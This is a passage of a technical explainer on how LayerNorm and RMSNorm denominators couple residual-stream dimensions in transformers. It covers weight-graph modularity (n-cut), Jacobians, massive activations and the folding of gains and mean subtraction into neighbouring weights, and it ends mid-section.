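# Layer normalization and RMSNorm as global couplings in transformer weight graphs

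## Normalization layers, the residual stream and weight graphs

Layer normalization rescales a vector of activations in a neural network to a standard size before the next layer uses it. Practically all large language models built on the transformer architecture contain either the original operation, LayerNorm, or a simpler variant, RMSNorm, as Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. Both divide every entry of the vector by one number that depends on all the entries. This matters to researchers who represent a network's weights as a graph and train the network so that the graph splits into disconnected pieces, because pieces with no weights between them still share the divisor.

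### The residual stream

A transformer language model cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, its embedding. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) use the name residual stream for this vector as it travels through the model. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The model is a stack of alternating layers. An attention layer moves information from one token's vector to another's, then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer passes each token's vector separately through a set of neurons.

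Both kinds of layer read the stream through a linear projection, compute something from it, and add a linear projection of the result back. Because layers only add to the stream, the vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into logits, one score for each vocabulary item, and the model predicts the next token from these.

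In the most common design, which goes by the name pre-norm or Pre-LN, normalization sits at every point where something reads the stream: before attention, before the MLP and before the unembedding. Writing Norm for either LayerNorm or RMSNorm, one attention layer and the MLP layer after it compute

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x')),$$

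and the model ends with $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_{\text{final}})$. Normalization acts only on the copy that a layer takes as input. The stream itself passes by unnormalized and can keep growing. GPT-2 small, the model in Heimersheim's experiments, has twelve such pairs of layers and so twenty-five normalization layers, each of which computes a fresh denominator for each token. On a text of 1,024 tokens that comes to 25,600 denominators.

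### What LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) introduced the operation in *Layer Normalization*. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta_i,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d x_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d (x_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of this one vector. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ hold one learned number per dimension and stay fixed after training. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the mean:

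$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)},\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d x_j^2}.$$

The normalization denominator is $\sigma$ in LayerNorm and $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ in RMSNorm. Implementations add a small constant to avoid division by zero. Take $x=(4,2,0,2)$ with all gains at 1 and biases at 0. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt2$, so LayerNorm gives about $(1.41,\,0,\,-1.41,\,0)$. The root mean square is $\sqrt6$, so RMSNorm gives about $(1.63,\,0.82,\,0,\,0.82)$. In general, $\mathrm{RMS}(x)^2=\mu^2+\sigma^2$, and the two operations agree exactly when the mean is zero.

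Ba and colleagues normalized the summed inputs to a layer of neurons, after the weight matrix and before the non-linearity. A pre-norm transformer uses the same arithmetic but normalizes the residual vector before the weight matrix, so rescaling the weights has a different effect. Doubling a matrix applied to the normalized vector doubles the layer's summed inputs, but doubling the whole residual vector leaves them unchanged.

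Ba and colleagues reasoned that training is slowed because a change in one layer's output causes highly correlated changes in the summed inputs to the next, so each layer has to learn while its inputs shift. Layer normalization reduces these shifts by fixing the mean and variance, and in their experiments, mostly on recurrent networks, it shortened training considerably. Zhang and Sennrich suspected that only the rescaling mattered, and tested this on English–German translation with a recurrent model. RMSNorm achieved BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations, of 22.4 and 23.7 on two test sets, compared with 22.6 and 23.6 for LayerNorm and 21.7 and 23.4 without normalization. A thousand training steps took 501 seconds with RMSNorm and 665 with LayerNorm. They lost little when they estimated the root mean square from only the first 6.25% of the entries (22.6 and 23.1),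 but gradients tended to explode when the number of entries was small.

Researchers have since proposed other explanations, including that normalization stops activations from growing without control. In a transformer, for example, RMSNorm scales the residual vector to length $\sqrt d$ before applying the gain, however long the vector has become, so every layer works on inputs of a predictable size.

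Batch normalization, an older method, also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, but it computes them separately for each neuron over a batch of training examples. After training, running averages replace the batch statistics. Each neuron's normalization then multiplies by one constant and adds another, and both can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Ba and colleagues observed that batch normalization with such expected statistics is only a reparameterization of the original network, and that layer normalization is not. LayerNorm computes its statistics across the neurons of the current vector, in the same way during training and use. All dimensions share one $\mu$ and one $\sigma$, which change with each token, so no stored constants can replace them exactly. Elhage and colleagues write that layer normalization merges into adjacent weights only "up to a variable scaling",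 while batch normalization merges completely.

### Where current models normalize

Early transformers used Post-LN, which normalizes the stream itself after each addition. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, say that Post-LN performs worse and needs delicate optimizer tuning. Pre-norm, which came later, trains more easily but lets the residual vector become very large. For pre-norm models trained with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero, they prove an upper bound on the vector's size that grows exponentially with depth. Their bound for Peri-LN, which normalizes both the input and the output of every layer, grows linearly. A given model may stay far below these bounds.

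According to *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026), most open-weight language models released since 2023 use RMSNorm, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. They differ more in where they put it. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) specifies RMSNorm on the input and output of each layer, and once more before the output head. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) compared reference code and found that OLMo 2 normalizes only outputs, although Kan and colleagues count the model as Peri-LN. Many models, including Qwen3 and Trinity Large, also apply QK-norm, which normalizes the queries and keys, the vectors that an attention layer compares to decide which tokens to draw from. Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, adopts the hybrid attention of Qwen3-Next, which Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, describes as using a zero-centered variant of RMSNorm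 on queries and keys. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small model from September 2026, combines ordinary pre-norm RMSNorm with a QK-norm that has no gain, and adds an RMSNorm directly after the embedding.

Some of these additions make a network harder to separate than others do. In Qwen3 and OPEN-1B, the QK-norm runs over the vector of one attention head at a time (a head is one of several units working in parallel in an attention layer), so its denominator couples only the dimensions of that head. A norm on a layer's output runs over all $d$ dimensions and adds another shared denominator. The model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) poses a different problem, because its residual stream holds several $d$-dimensional vectors per token. The model mixes these vectors from layer to layer and combines them into a single vector for each layer's input, so anyone drawing its graph must first decide what counts as a residual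 dimension.

### Weight graphs and the normalized cut

People want separable networks for two reasons. The first is that they are easier to interpret. If a network consists of modules that work independently, an analyst can study each by itself and then combine the findings. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) give this reason in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. The second is that unwanted knowledge could be removed. If a model stored everything it had learned about making pathogens in one module, its developer could delete that module without changing what the others compute, provided the modules really were independent.

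Filan and colleagues turn a network's weights into a graph to measure how far the network splits into groups of neurons. In a multilayer perceptron, every neuron becomes a vertex, including the input pixels and the output logits. An edge joins each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, and its weight $A_{ij}$ is the absolute value of the network weight between them. The graph leaves out biases. For convolutional networks with batch normalization, they first divide the weights by the running standard deviation and multiply them by the gain, which is valid because both are constant after training.

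The degree of a vertex is the total weight of its edges, $d_i=\sum_j A_{ij}$, and the volume of a group of vertices $X$ is the sum of their degrees, $\mathrm{vol}(X)=\sum_{i\in X} d_i$. Let $W(X,\bar X)$ be the total weight of the edges that run from $X$ to the rest of the graph. For a division into $k$ groups the normalized cut, or n-cut, is

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

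Suppose a graph has two groups, with edges of total weight 10 inside each and edges of total weight 2 between them. An internal edge counts towards the degrees of both its ends, so each group's volume is $2\cdot 10+2=22$, and the n-cut is $2/22+2/22$, or about 0.18. The n-cut is 0 if no edges cross between groups, and it is at most $k$, the number of groups, because each term is at most 1. The untrained perceptrons of Filan and colleagues scored between 10.2 and 10.4 with twelve groups.

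The n-cut describes a network well only if the groups have roughly equal volumes, because a small group of neurons disconnected from all the others contributes a term of zero and gives no information about the rest. Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is also NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact answer for large graphs. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, an approximate method based on the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from $A$, so the value they report for a network may be higher than the true minimum.

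Their graphs cover perceptrons and convolutional networks. The natural extension to transformers is to give each residual dimension a vertex as well. One vertex can represent a dimension at every layer, since every layer adds to the same $d$ coordinates. An MLP neuron then has edges to the residual dimensions it reads from and writes to. An attention head computes one attention pattern from all of its query and key dimensions and multiplies all of its value dimensions (the content it moves between tokens) by that pattern. Its dimensions therefore depend on one another even where no weight connects them, so the whole head has to go into one group.

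The n-cut of a weight graph also depends on the choice of basis. Elhage and colleagues point out that, leaving normalization aside, rotating the residual stream together with every matrix that touches it doesn't change the model's behaviour. The rotation does change the entries of the matrices, and so changes the graph. A function with a high n-cut in one basis might therefore look separable in another.

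Now let the residual dimensions and neurons fall into two groups, $A$ and $B$, and list the members of $A$ first. A weight matrix is block-diagonal if it has the form

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}W_{AA}&0\\0&W_{BB}\end{pmatrix},$$

with zeros wherever a weight would connect one group to the other. The groups are then called blocks. When every matrix inside the layers has this form, no edge joins the blocks and the n-cut of the division is 0. In a model without normalization that would settle the question. The $A$ part of the stream after any layer would depend only on the $A$ part before it, and so on back to the embedding. The blocks would still start from the same tokens, and the unembedding would add their contributions to each logit, so whoever builds the graph must say whether the vocabulary belongs to it. Filan and colleagues faced the same choice: they kept inputs and outputs as vertices for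 perceptrons, and for convolutional networks they left out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end.

Real transformers normalize using a denominator that they compute for each token from every residual dimension. This denominator is not a weight, so the weight graph does not include it. A division of the graph into two blocks can therefore have an n-cut of exactly zero even though each block still affects the other through the shared denominator.

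## How the normalization denominator links every residual dimension

### Two blocks and one divisor

Split one token's residual vector into the parts that belong to the two blocks, $x=(x_A,x_B)$, and set all gains to 1, since a gain only multiplies its own dimension by a constant. RMSNorm divides both parts by the same number, so block $A$ receives

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_A=\frac{x_A}{r},\qquad r^2=\frac{|x_A|^2+|x_B|^2}{d},$$

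where $|x_A|$ is the length of $x_A$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Block $B$ appears in this formula only through its squared length. Rotate $x_B$, or flip the signs of its entries, and $A$'s input stays exactly the same. Lengthen $x_B$, and every entry of $A$'s input shrinks by the same factor. Each normalization layer therefore passes one number per token from $B$ to $A$. That number changes the length of what $A$ reads and leaves its direction alone. The same is true from $A$ to $B$. LayerNorm does this to the vector that remains after it subtracts the mean, which is a separate, linear link between the dimensions.

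Block-diagonal weights can't remove the dependence, because they act before and after the normalization, and its sum of squares runs over all $d$ dimensions whatever the weights are. The one exception is a network in which the block lengths never vary. If $|x_B|$ were the same for every token at a given layer, $r$ would depend on $x_A$ alone, and if $|x_A|$ were constant too, $r$ would be a fixed number that could be absorbed into the next weight matrix. Nothing in ordinary training keeps these lengths constant, and layers add different outputs for different tokens. Even if the lengths were constant, setting $B$ to zero would change $r$, so anyone removing the block would have to replace it with a constant vector of the same length.

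Implementations also add a small constant $\varepsilon$ inside the square root. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) write the full denominator as $\sqrt{|x|^2/d+\varepsilon}$. If the residual vector were so short that $\varepsilon$ dominated, the denominator would barely change with the vector, and the link between dimensions would be weak. With the common setting $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, this requires a root mean square well below 0.003, so the formulas below omit $\varepsilon$.

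### Deleting a block

Take four residual dimensions, two per block, and keep $x_A=(1,1)$ throughout.

| $x_B$ | $r$ | What $A$ reads |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 1 | $(1,\,1)$ |
| $(5,3)$ | 3 | $(0.33,\,0.33)$ |
| $(0,0)$, block deleted | 0.71 | $(1.41,\,1.41)$ |

$A$'s content and the weight graph are the same in every row, but the input to $A$'s layers is more than four times as large in the last row as in the second.

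A general rule covers the deletions. Let $s$ be the share of the total squared length that the deleted block held, $s=|x_B|^2/|x|^2$. Setting the block to zero leaves a squared length of $(1-s)|x|^2$, so $r$ falls by a factor of $\sqrt{1-s}$, and everything that remains grows by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-s}}.$$

Deleting one of eight blocks of equal length gives a factor of 1.07. Deleting $x_B=(5,3)$, which holds 34/36 of the squared length, gives 4.24. The factor rises slowly at first and then steeply. Deleting half of the squared length gives 1.41, deleting 90% gives 3.16 and deleting 99% gives 10. If there are more than two blocks, all the remaining blocks are multiplied by the same factor.

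This assumes that the deleted dimensions stay in the vector as zeros. Removing them from the code usually also makes RMSNorm average over fewer dimensions, so the factor becomes $\sqrt{d'/d}\,/\sqrt{1-s}$, where $d'$ is the number of dimensions left. If the deleted block is one of eight with equal widths and lengths, the two effects cancel exactly. In the example with $x_B=(5,3)$ they don't, and $A$ reads $(1,1)$, three times what it read before the deletion. The two ways of deleting a block therefore produce different models. Replacing the block with its average over many tokens gives yet another result, because the average vector usually keeps some length, though less than the block had on a typical token.

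### The Jacobian

Deletion is a large change. For small ones, the relevant object is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Since $\partial r/\partial x_j = x_j/(dr)$, differentiating $x_i/r$ gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\frac{x_i}{r}=\frac{\delta_{ij}}{r}-\frac{x_i x_j}{d\,r^3},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Because $dr^2=|x|^2$, the whole matrix is

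$$J=\frac1r\left(I-uu^{\top}\right),\qquad u=\frac{x}{|x|}.$$

The identity term $I$ is ordinary rescaling, in which each dimension affects only itself. The term $uu^{\top}$ has the entry $u_iu_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$, so it is dense, connecting every pair of dimensions that both have non-zero values. It also has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single vector. With gains, each row $i$ of $J$ is also multiplied by $\gamma_i$.

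Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, gives the same formula and traces the rank-one term to the dependence of the scale on $x$. In one experiment, Everett blocked the gradient through the denominator, which left the forward pass unchanged but made the Jacobian a multiple of the identity. If code treats the denominator as a constant, a derivative test of separation will therefore show zero influence between blocks that do influence each other.

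In a wide model it is easy to overlook the term even in a correct Jacobian. If all $d$ entries of $x$ have similar sizes, each entry of $u$ is about $1/\sqrt d$, and each off-diagonal entry of $uu^{\top}$ is about $1/d$. With 4,096 dimensions that is 0.00024, compared with nearly 1 on the diagonal. But these small entries all act together. The part of the Jacobian that leads from $B$ to $A$ is $-\tfrac1r u_A u_B^{\top}$, and the most it can stretch a change in $x_B$ is

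$$\frac{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}{r},$$

which for two blocks of equal length is half of $1/r$ at any width. A change in $x_B$ has this full effect when it points along $x_B$, making the block longer or shorter. A change at right angles to $x_B$ has no effect to first order. Put as percentages, lengthening $B$ by 1% shrinks what $A$ reads by about $s$%, so with equal blocks a 10% increase in $B$ costs $A$ about 5%. A test that perturbs $B$ in random directions will mostly miss this, since in a wide block a random direction is nearly at right angles to $x_B$.

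Everett also measured how much the rank-one term contributes to the loss of gradient rank in untrained Post-LN networks, and found that it contributes at most 0.4% of the full rank. Rank counts the independent directions a gradient keeps, so this figure doesn't limit the influence between blocks, because $B$ needs only one direction to rescale all of $A$.

The Jacobian also has consequences for training. Multiplying it by $u$ gives zero, so lengthening the whole vector changes nothing. Kanavalau and colleagues apply this to the final normalization, before the logits, and prove that the gradient of the loss there has no component along the residual vector. Split that gradient into $g_A$ and $g_B$, and their result becomes

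$$g_A\cdot x_A=-\,g_B\cdot x_B.$$

If making $A$ 1% longer at that point would lower the loss, making $B$ 1% longer would raise it by the same amount, even when no weight joins the two blocks.

A long block also weakens the gradients that flow back into the others. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves that RMSNorm amplifies a backpropagated gradient by at most the largest gain divided by the root mean square of the input vector.

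With $x_B=(5,3)$ and gains of 1, the bound in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* is one third for both $A$'s and $B$'s dimensions. It applies only to gradients that pass through the normalized branch. Gradients that bypass the layer through the residual stream keep their size.

### From the divisor into attention, neurons and later layers

The rule that $B$ never changes the direction of $A$ holds only at the output of the normalization. Later operations turn a change in length into other kinds of change.

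If an attention head lies wholly in block $A$, and leaving biases aside, its score for the query of the current token $t$ and the key of an earlier token $j$ is

$$\mathrm{score}_{tj}=\frac{(W_Q x_{A,t})\cdot(W_K x_{A,j})}{r_t\,r_j\,\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the head's dimension. Two denominators appear here, one for each token. The query's $r_t$ divides all the scores alike, which makes the attention pattern flatter or sharper. The key's $r_j$ affects only token $j$, so the length of $B$ at that token changes how strongly a head in $A$ attends to it. Suppose a head has scores of 1 and 0 for two tokens, and so gives them 73% and 27% of its attention. Delete a block that holds half the squared length at every token, and both denominators shrink by $\sqrt2$. The first score doubles, and the split becomes 88% to 12%. The head now draws a different mixture of content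 from the two tokens, and the direction of its output changes.

QK-norm removes this route in a network with block-diagonal weights. The query is $W_Q x_{A,t}/r_t$, and normalizing it within the head cancels $r_t$, as it does for the key. The values and the MLP inputs still carry the factor $1/r_j$, because QK-norm doesn't normalize them. The cancellation also fails when the head reads from both blocks, since shrinking one part of its input relative to the other rotates the query.

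When all the inputs to an MLP's non-linearity are rescaled by the same factor, its outputs can change by different factors. GPT-2 uses a smooth function called GELU, which turns inputs of 1 and −1 into about 0.84 and −0.16. Multiplying both inputs by 1.41 changes the outputs to 1.30 and −0.11, so one neuron's output grows by 55% and the other's shrinks by 30%. Llama and many later models instead use SwiGLU, which passes one projection of the input through a smooth gate and multiplies the result by a second projection. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found tokens in Llama 2 7B for which the gates in certain MLP layers passed their inputs through almost unchanged. For those tokens, the layer's output is roughly quadratic in its input, so scaling the input by 1.41 scales the output by about 2.

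Even a purely linear layer turns a difference in length into a difference in direction, because the model adds the layer's rescaled output to the unnormalized stream. If a layer in $A$ copies the first entry of its input back into the first dimension, then in the three cases of the table $x_A=(1,1)$ becomes $(2,1)$, $(1.33,1)$ and $(2.41,1)$. These vectors point in different directions solely because of $B$. Their lengths also differ, so at the next normalization $A$ changes the input to layers in $B$. Attention carries these effects to later tokens. Each normalization passes only one number per token, so in a deep network $B$ can affect $A$ through many such numbers.

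### Dimensions large enough to set the scale

A dimension's effect on the denominator depends on its share of the vector's squared length, and in trained transformers these shares can be extremely uneven. Some values, which researchers call massive activations, are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. In a vector of 4,096 entries, an entry 64 times as large as each of the others holds about half the squared length. An entry 1,000 times as large holds 99.6% and reduces every other dimension's normalized value to about a sixteenth of what it would be without that entry.

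Sun and colleagues traced how such values arise in Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 layers (counting attention and MLP separately) writes them into the residual stream. They persist because later layers only add to the stream, and what they add to the same dimensions is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Layer 62 then cancels them with large values of the opposite sign. They appear at only a few tokens, mainly the first token and delimiters such as full stops. In the models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items developed them when placed first in the text. After RMSNorm, the few large dimensions dominate these tokens' vectors, making them almost identical whatever the token.

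This changes the pattern of coupling more than it strengthens it. In the 4,096-entry example, if the other 4,095 entries form two equal blocks, each holds about 0.2% of the squared length, and doubling the length of one raises the denominator by only 0.3%. The two blocks barely rescale each other any more. Halving the single large entry, however, nearly doubles every other entry after normalization. Whichever block contains that entry controls the scale for the rest of the network at that token.

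Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, describe a related pattern that reaches far more tokens. They use the name residual sinks for dimensions that stay unusually large on most tokens, and they found them in Qwen3, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. In Qwen3-Next the largest activation was only 38.5, with no massive activations, yet dimension 1572 still stood above all others on token after token. Qiu and colleagues argue that these dimensions serve mainly to rescale the others. Their evidence includes the gains: in a 24.6-billion-parameter model, most gains stayed near 1, while the gain of the sink dimension fell as low as 0.004. They also prove that if one dimension holds a share $s$ of the squared length, and its gain is at most $\delta$ times the largest gain, the root mean square of the normalized vector is at most the largest gain times

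$$\sqrt{(1-s)+\delta^2 s}.$$

With $\delta$ near zero this is $\sqrt{1-s}$, the reciprocal of the deletion factor.

RMSNorm applies gains after the division, so a dimension with a tiny gain still counts in full towards the denominator. But multiplying that gain into the weights that read from the dimension shrinks those edges almost to zero. The graph then shows a vertex with hardly any outgoing connections, even though it may be the one that every other dimension depends on most.

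Experiments that limit large activations suggest that models rely on them. Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens with capped residual activations. A cap of 100 made training diverge, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. But much of the damage seems to come through attention. With a learned gate on the attention output, which reduces the model's need for massive activations, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003.

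*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It derives the same attenuation for both LayerNorm and RMSNorm. A dimension of magnitude $M$ scales the others by $1/\sqrt{1+M^2/E}$, which equals $\sqrt{1-s}$, where $E$ is the sum of the other dimensions' squares. The experiments used Wan2.1-1.3B, which is a video generation model, but the arithmetic of the normalization is the same as in a language model. They changed dimension 1188, one of 1,536, at selected tokens. Setting it to zero raised the next attention and MLP layers' writes at those tokens to 1.3–1.5 times normal. Setting it to 2.5 times its largest value across the video cut the writes to about half. If the writes had grown in proportion to the inputs, the increase after zeroing would put the dimension's share at roughly 40–55%. At tokens where the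 dimension was not changed, attention writes moved to 1.07 and 0.89 times normal, while MLP writes stayed nearly constant, as expected if the effect travels between tokens through attention.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, give a reason not to focus on a single dimension. In a language model with 51 million parameters, they deleted the largest dimension at the token that attracted the most attention. The root mean square changed by only about 5%, which means that dimension contributed about 10% of the sum of squares. They also enlarged either the top dimension alone or the top sixteen together, with the same effect on the root mean square in both cases. The model removed 73% of the excess in the first case and 71% in the second, which suggests that the combined scale is what matters. But their model was small and briefly trained,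 and there was no sharp gap in size between its large dimensions and the rest. In Pythia-410m, a larger public model, a few dimensions separated from the others during training, and the gap was about 17-fold by the end. A single dimension could matter much more in a model like that.

McClendon and colleagues also say that large residual values have little effect on the forward pass, because later layers receive only normalized inputs. This is true when the whole vector grows, but when one dimension grows by itself, the others shrink relative to it, as the video experiment shows. The description fits better once one dimension already dominates, because the normalized vector is then nearly constant and further growth changes it little.

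The training setup affects how large these values become. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and recorded a largest activation of 3,818 with ordinary weight decay and 12,275 without it. Adding an RMSNorm to each layer's output reduced the largest activation to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error (9.8 compared with 10.1). This only partly helps someone trying to separate a network, because each added norm introduces another shared denominator.

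No one can know in advance which dimensions will be large. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed in their random seed, and the runs shared none of their top three dimensions. Within a run, the eventual top three held the first three ranks from about step 4,000 of 143,000. In their own small model, the same three dimensions were largest on ten unrelated passages of text. Because neither the architecture nor another run identifies the large dimensions, researchers have to find them in each trained model by recording its activations.

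## Folding gains, biases and mean subtraction into neighbouring weights

LayerNorm subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a gain and adds a bias. Only the division is nonlinear, so a researcher can fold the other operations into the neighbouring weights and biases without changing what the model computes. This has to happen before drawing the weight graph, because a trained model's raw weights can make the model look far more separated than it is.

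### The procedure

Suppose a matrix $W$ with bias $b$ reads the output of a LayerNorm, so that the model computes $y=W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)+b$. Each row of $W$ belongs to a neuron and each column to a residual dimension. Subtracting the mean from $x$ is the same as multiplying $x$ by $I-\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}/d$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of $d$ ones. The fold takes three steps:

1. Replace $b$ by $b'=b+W\beta$, using the original $W$.
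2. Replace $W$ by $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$, which multiplies column $j$ by the gain $\gamma_j$.
3. Multiply the result on the right by $I-\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}/d$, which subtracts from each row its own mean.

The model then computes the same $y$ as

$$y=\frac{W'x}{\sigma}+b',\qquad W'=W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\left(I-\frac{\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}}{d}\right).$$

RMSNorm doesn't subtract a mean and has no bias, so it needs only the second step.

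The order of multiplying by the gains and subtracting the mean matters. For a row $(1,-1)$ with gains of 2 and 1, multiplying by the gains gives $(2,-1)$, and then subtracting the mean of 0.5 gives $(1.5,-1.5)$. Subtracting the mean first leaves the row unchanged, because its mean is already zero, and multiplying by the gains then gives $(2,-1)$, which is a different function of $x$.

The third step removes the mean from the numerator only. Computing the standard deviation $\sigma$ in the denominator still requires the mean, unless the vectors in the residual stream have mean zero. Everything in the stream comes from the embedding and the layers that write to it, so we can ensure this by subtracting the mean of each column from every writing matrix, and the mean of each embedding vector and output bias from that vector. Then $\sigma$ equals $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, and LayerNorm becomes RMSNorm.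 Heimersheim treats the two as equivalent after folding, and this last change makes the equivalence exact.

Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) extend the idea beyond transformers in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*. They analyse the structure of an arbitrary network to find the LayerNorms whose mean subtraction can be moved into upstream linear layers, then replace them with RMSNorms without changing the network's function.

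### Which matrices to change

TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of transformers, does this folding through its `fold_ln` option, so most interpretability researchers don't write the code themselves. The library's notes, *further comments*, go through the algebra and argue that a gain and the matrix that reads it should never count as separate objects. They also point out that a model that applies LayerNorm at every read from its residual stream never uses the all-ones direction, so it effectively has one dimension fewer than its nominal width.

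Several matrices usually take the output of the same normalization layer as input, and the gain has to be folded into all of them. In a SwiGLU MLP, these are the gate and up projections. For attention, the documentation in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* describes how the library multiplies one gain vector into the query, key and value matrices of every head. Where a model has no biases on these matrices, as in GPT-Neo, the library creates them to hold the term $W\beta$. For RMSNorm, the user should switch off both the bias fold and the centring.

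Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix to embed tokens and produce logits. The gain of the final normalization applies only when producing logits, so the fold requires two copies of the matrix, one with the gain and one without. In a graph that includes the vocabulary, each token then has different edges for input and output. If training continues, the code has to compute both copies from the shared matrix at every step. Otherwise the two copies become separate parameters, and the model can learn functions that the original couldn't represent.

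Users also need to check whether the weights they have loaded are folded. Older versions of TransformerLens folded weights by default, but since version 3.0 the new loader keeps the raw weights. According to *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` turns on folding and leaves the LayerNorm modules as pure normalization. Someone who moves an old graph-building script to the new loader without this call gets a graph of unfolded weights and can't detect the mistake from the model's output.

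### Where the same fold fails

The fold works if a normalization layer's output goes directly and only into linear maps. The TransformerLens source code in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* skips the fold, with a warning, for several kinds of model, only some of which violate this condition.

OLMo 2 does. It normalizes what a layer writes, so a layer with output matrix $W$ and internal activations $z$ adds

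$$\gamma\odot\frac{Wz}{\mathrm{RMS}(Wz)}$$

to the stream, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Moving $\gamma$ backwards into $W$ would change the denominator, since $W$ comes before the division. Moving it forwards fails because the stream adds this vector to others that don't carry the gain. The graph can still use $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W$ for its edges, as long as the model goes on computing the denominator from $W$ alone. But the overall size of these edges means nothing: multiply $W$ by 10 and the layer writes exactly the same vector. A graph of such a model should therefore first scale each output matrix to a standard size. In a model that normalizes both the inputs and the outputs of its layers, the ordinary fold works for the input gains and fails for the output gains.

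QK-norm causes a similar difficulty, because its gains come after the query and key matrices and after the division. If the norm covers one head at a time, these gains don't matter for separation, since the whole head sits in one block. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, distinguishes this headwise form from one that normalizes across the full layer. In the full-layer form, all the heads share a denominator, which links heads in different blocks in a way that folding can't remove.

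The other two cases where the library skips the fold are less common. Shortformer-style models add a position vector to the input of the query and key matrices just before the multiplication, so a gain folded into those matrices would rescale the position vector too. In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. The fold would be mathematically valid there if the gain went into the router and every expert, but the library doesn't do it.

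### Why unfolded weights mislead

Divide a column of $W$ by 10 and multiply the corresponding gain by 10. The product is the same, so the function is the same, but the edges in the unfolded graph have shrunk. Consider two neurons that read four residual dimensions through

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&1\\0&1&1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with all gains at 1. Block $A$ contains the first neuron and dimensions 1 and 2. Block $B$ contains the second neuron and dimensions 3 and 4. Each block has edges of total weight 2 inside it, and edges of total weight 2 run between the blocks. The volumes are $2\cdot2+2=6$, and the n-cut is $2/6+2/6$, or 0.67.

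Dimensions 2 and 4 have all the crossing edges. Divide their columns by 10 and raise their gains to 10. The unfolded graph now has a weight of 1.1 inside each block and 0.2 between them, and its n-cut is 0.17. With a factor of $c$ instead of 10, it is

$$\frac{2}{c+2},$$

which approaches zero as $c$ grows. The two neurons compute exactly what they did before, and each still reads from the other block as strongly as ever. In the folded graph the n-cut is 0.67 for every $c$.

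A modularity penalty on the unfolded weights would reward this change, and gradient descent could easily make it, since scaling the gains and columns by inverse factors leaves the prediction error unchanged. Weight decay can add to the problem. If it applies to the matrices but not the gains, as is common, it also favours small columns with large gains. The remedy is to compute the penalty from $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ and let its gradient flow into both factors.

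### Gains keep the blocks, mean subtraction doesn't

Multiplying a column by a gain leaves its zeros at zero, so a block-diagonal matrix stays block-diagonal after the first two steps of the fold. The third step is different. Let the first two of four dimensions form block $A$, and let a neuron in $A$ have the row $(2,2,0,0)$ after the gains. Its mean is 1, so the folded row is

$$(1,\,1,\,-1,\,-1).$$

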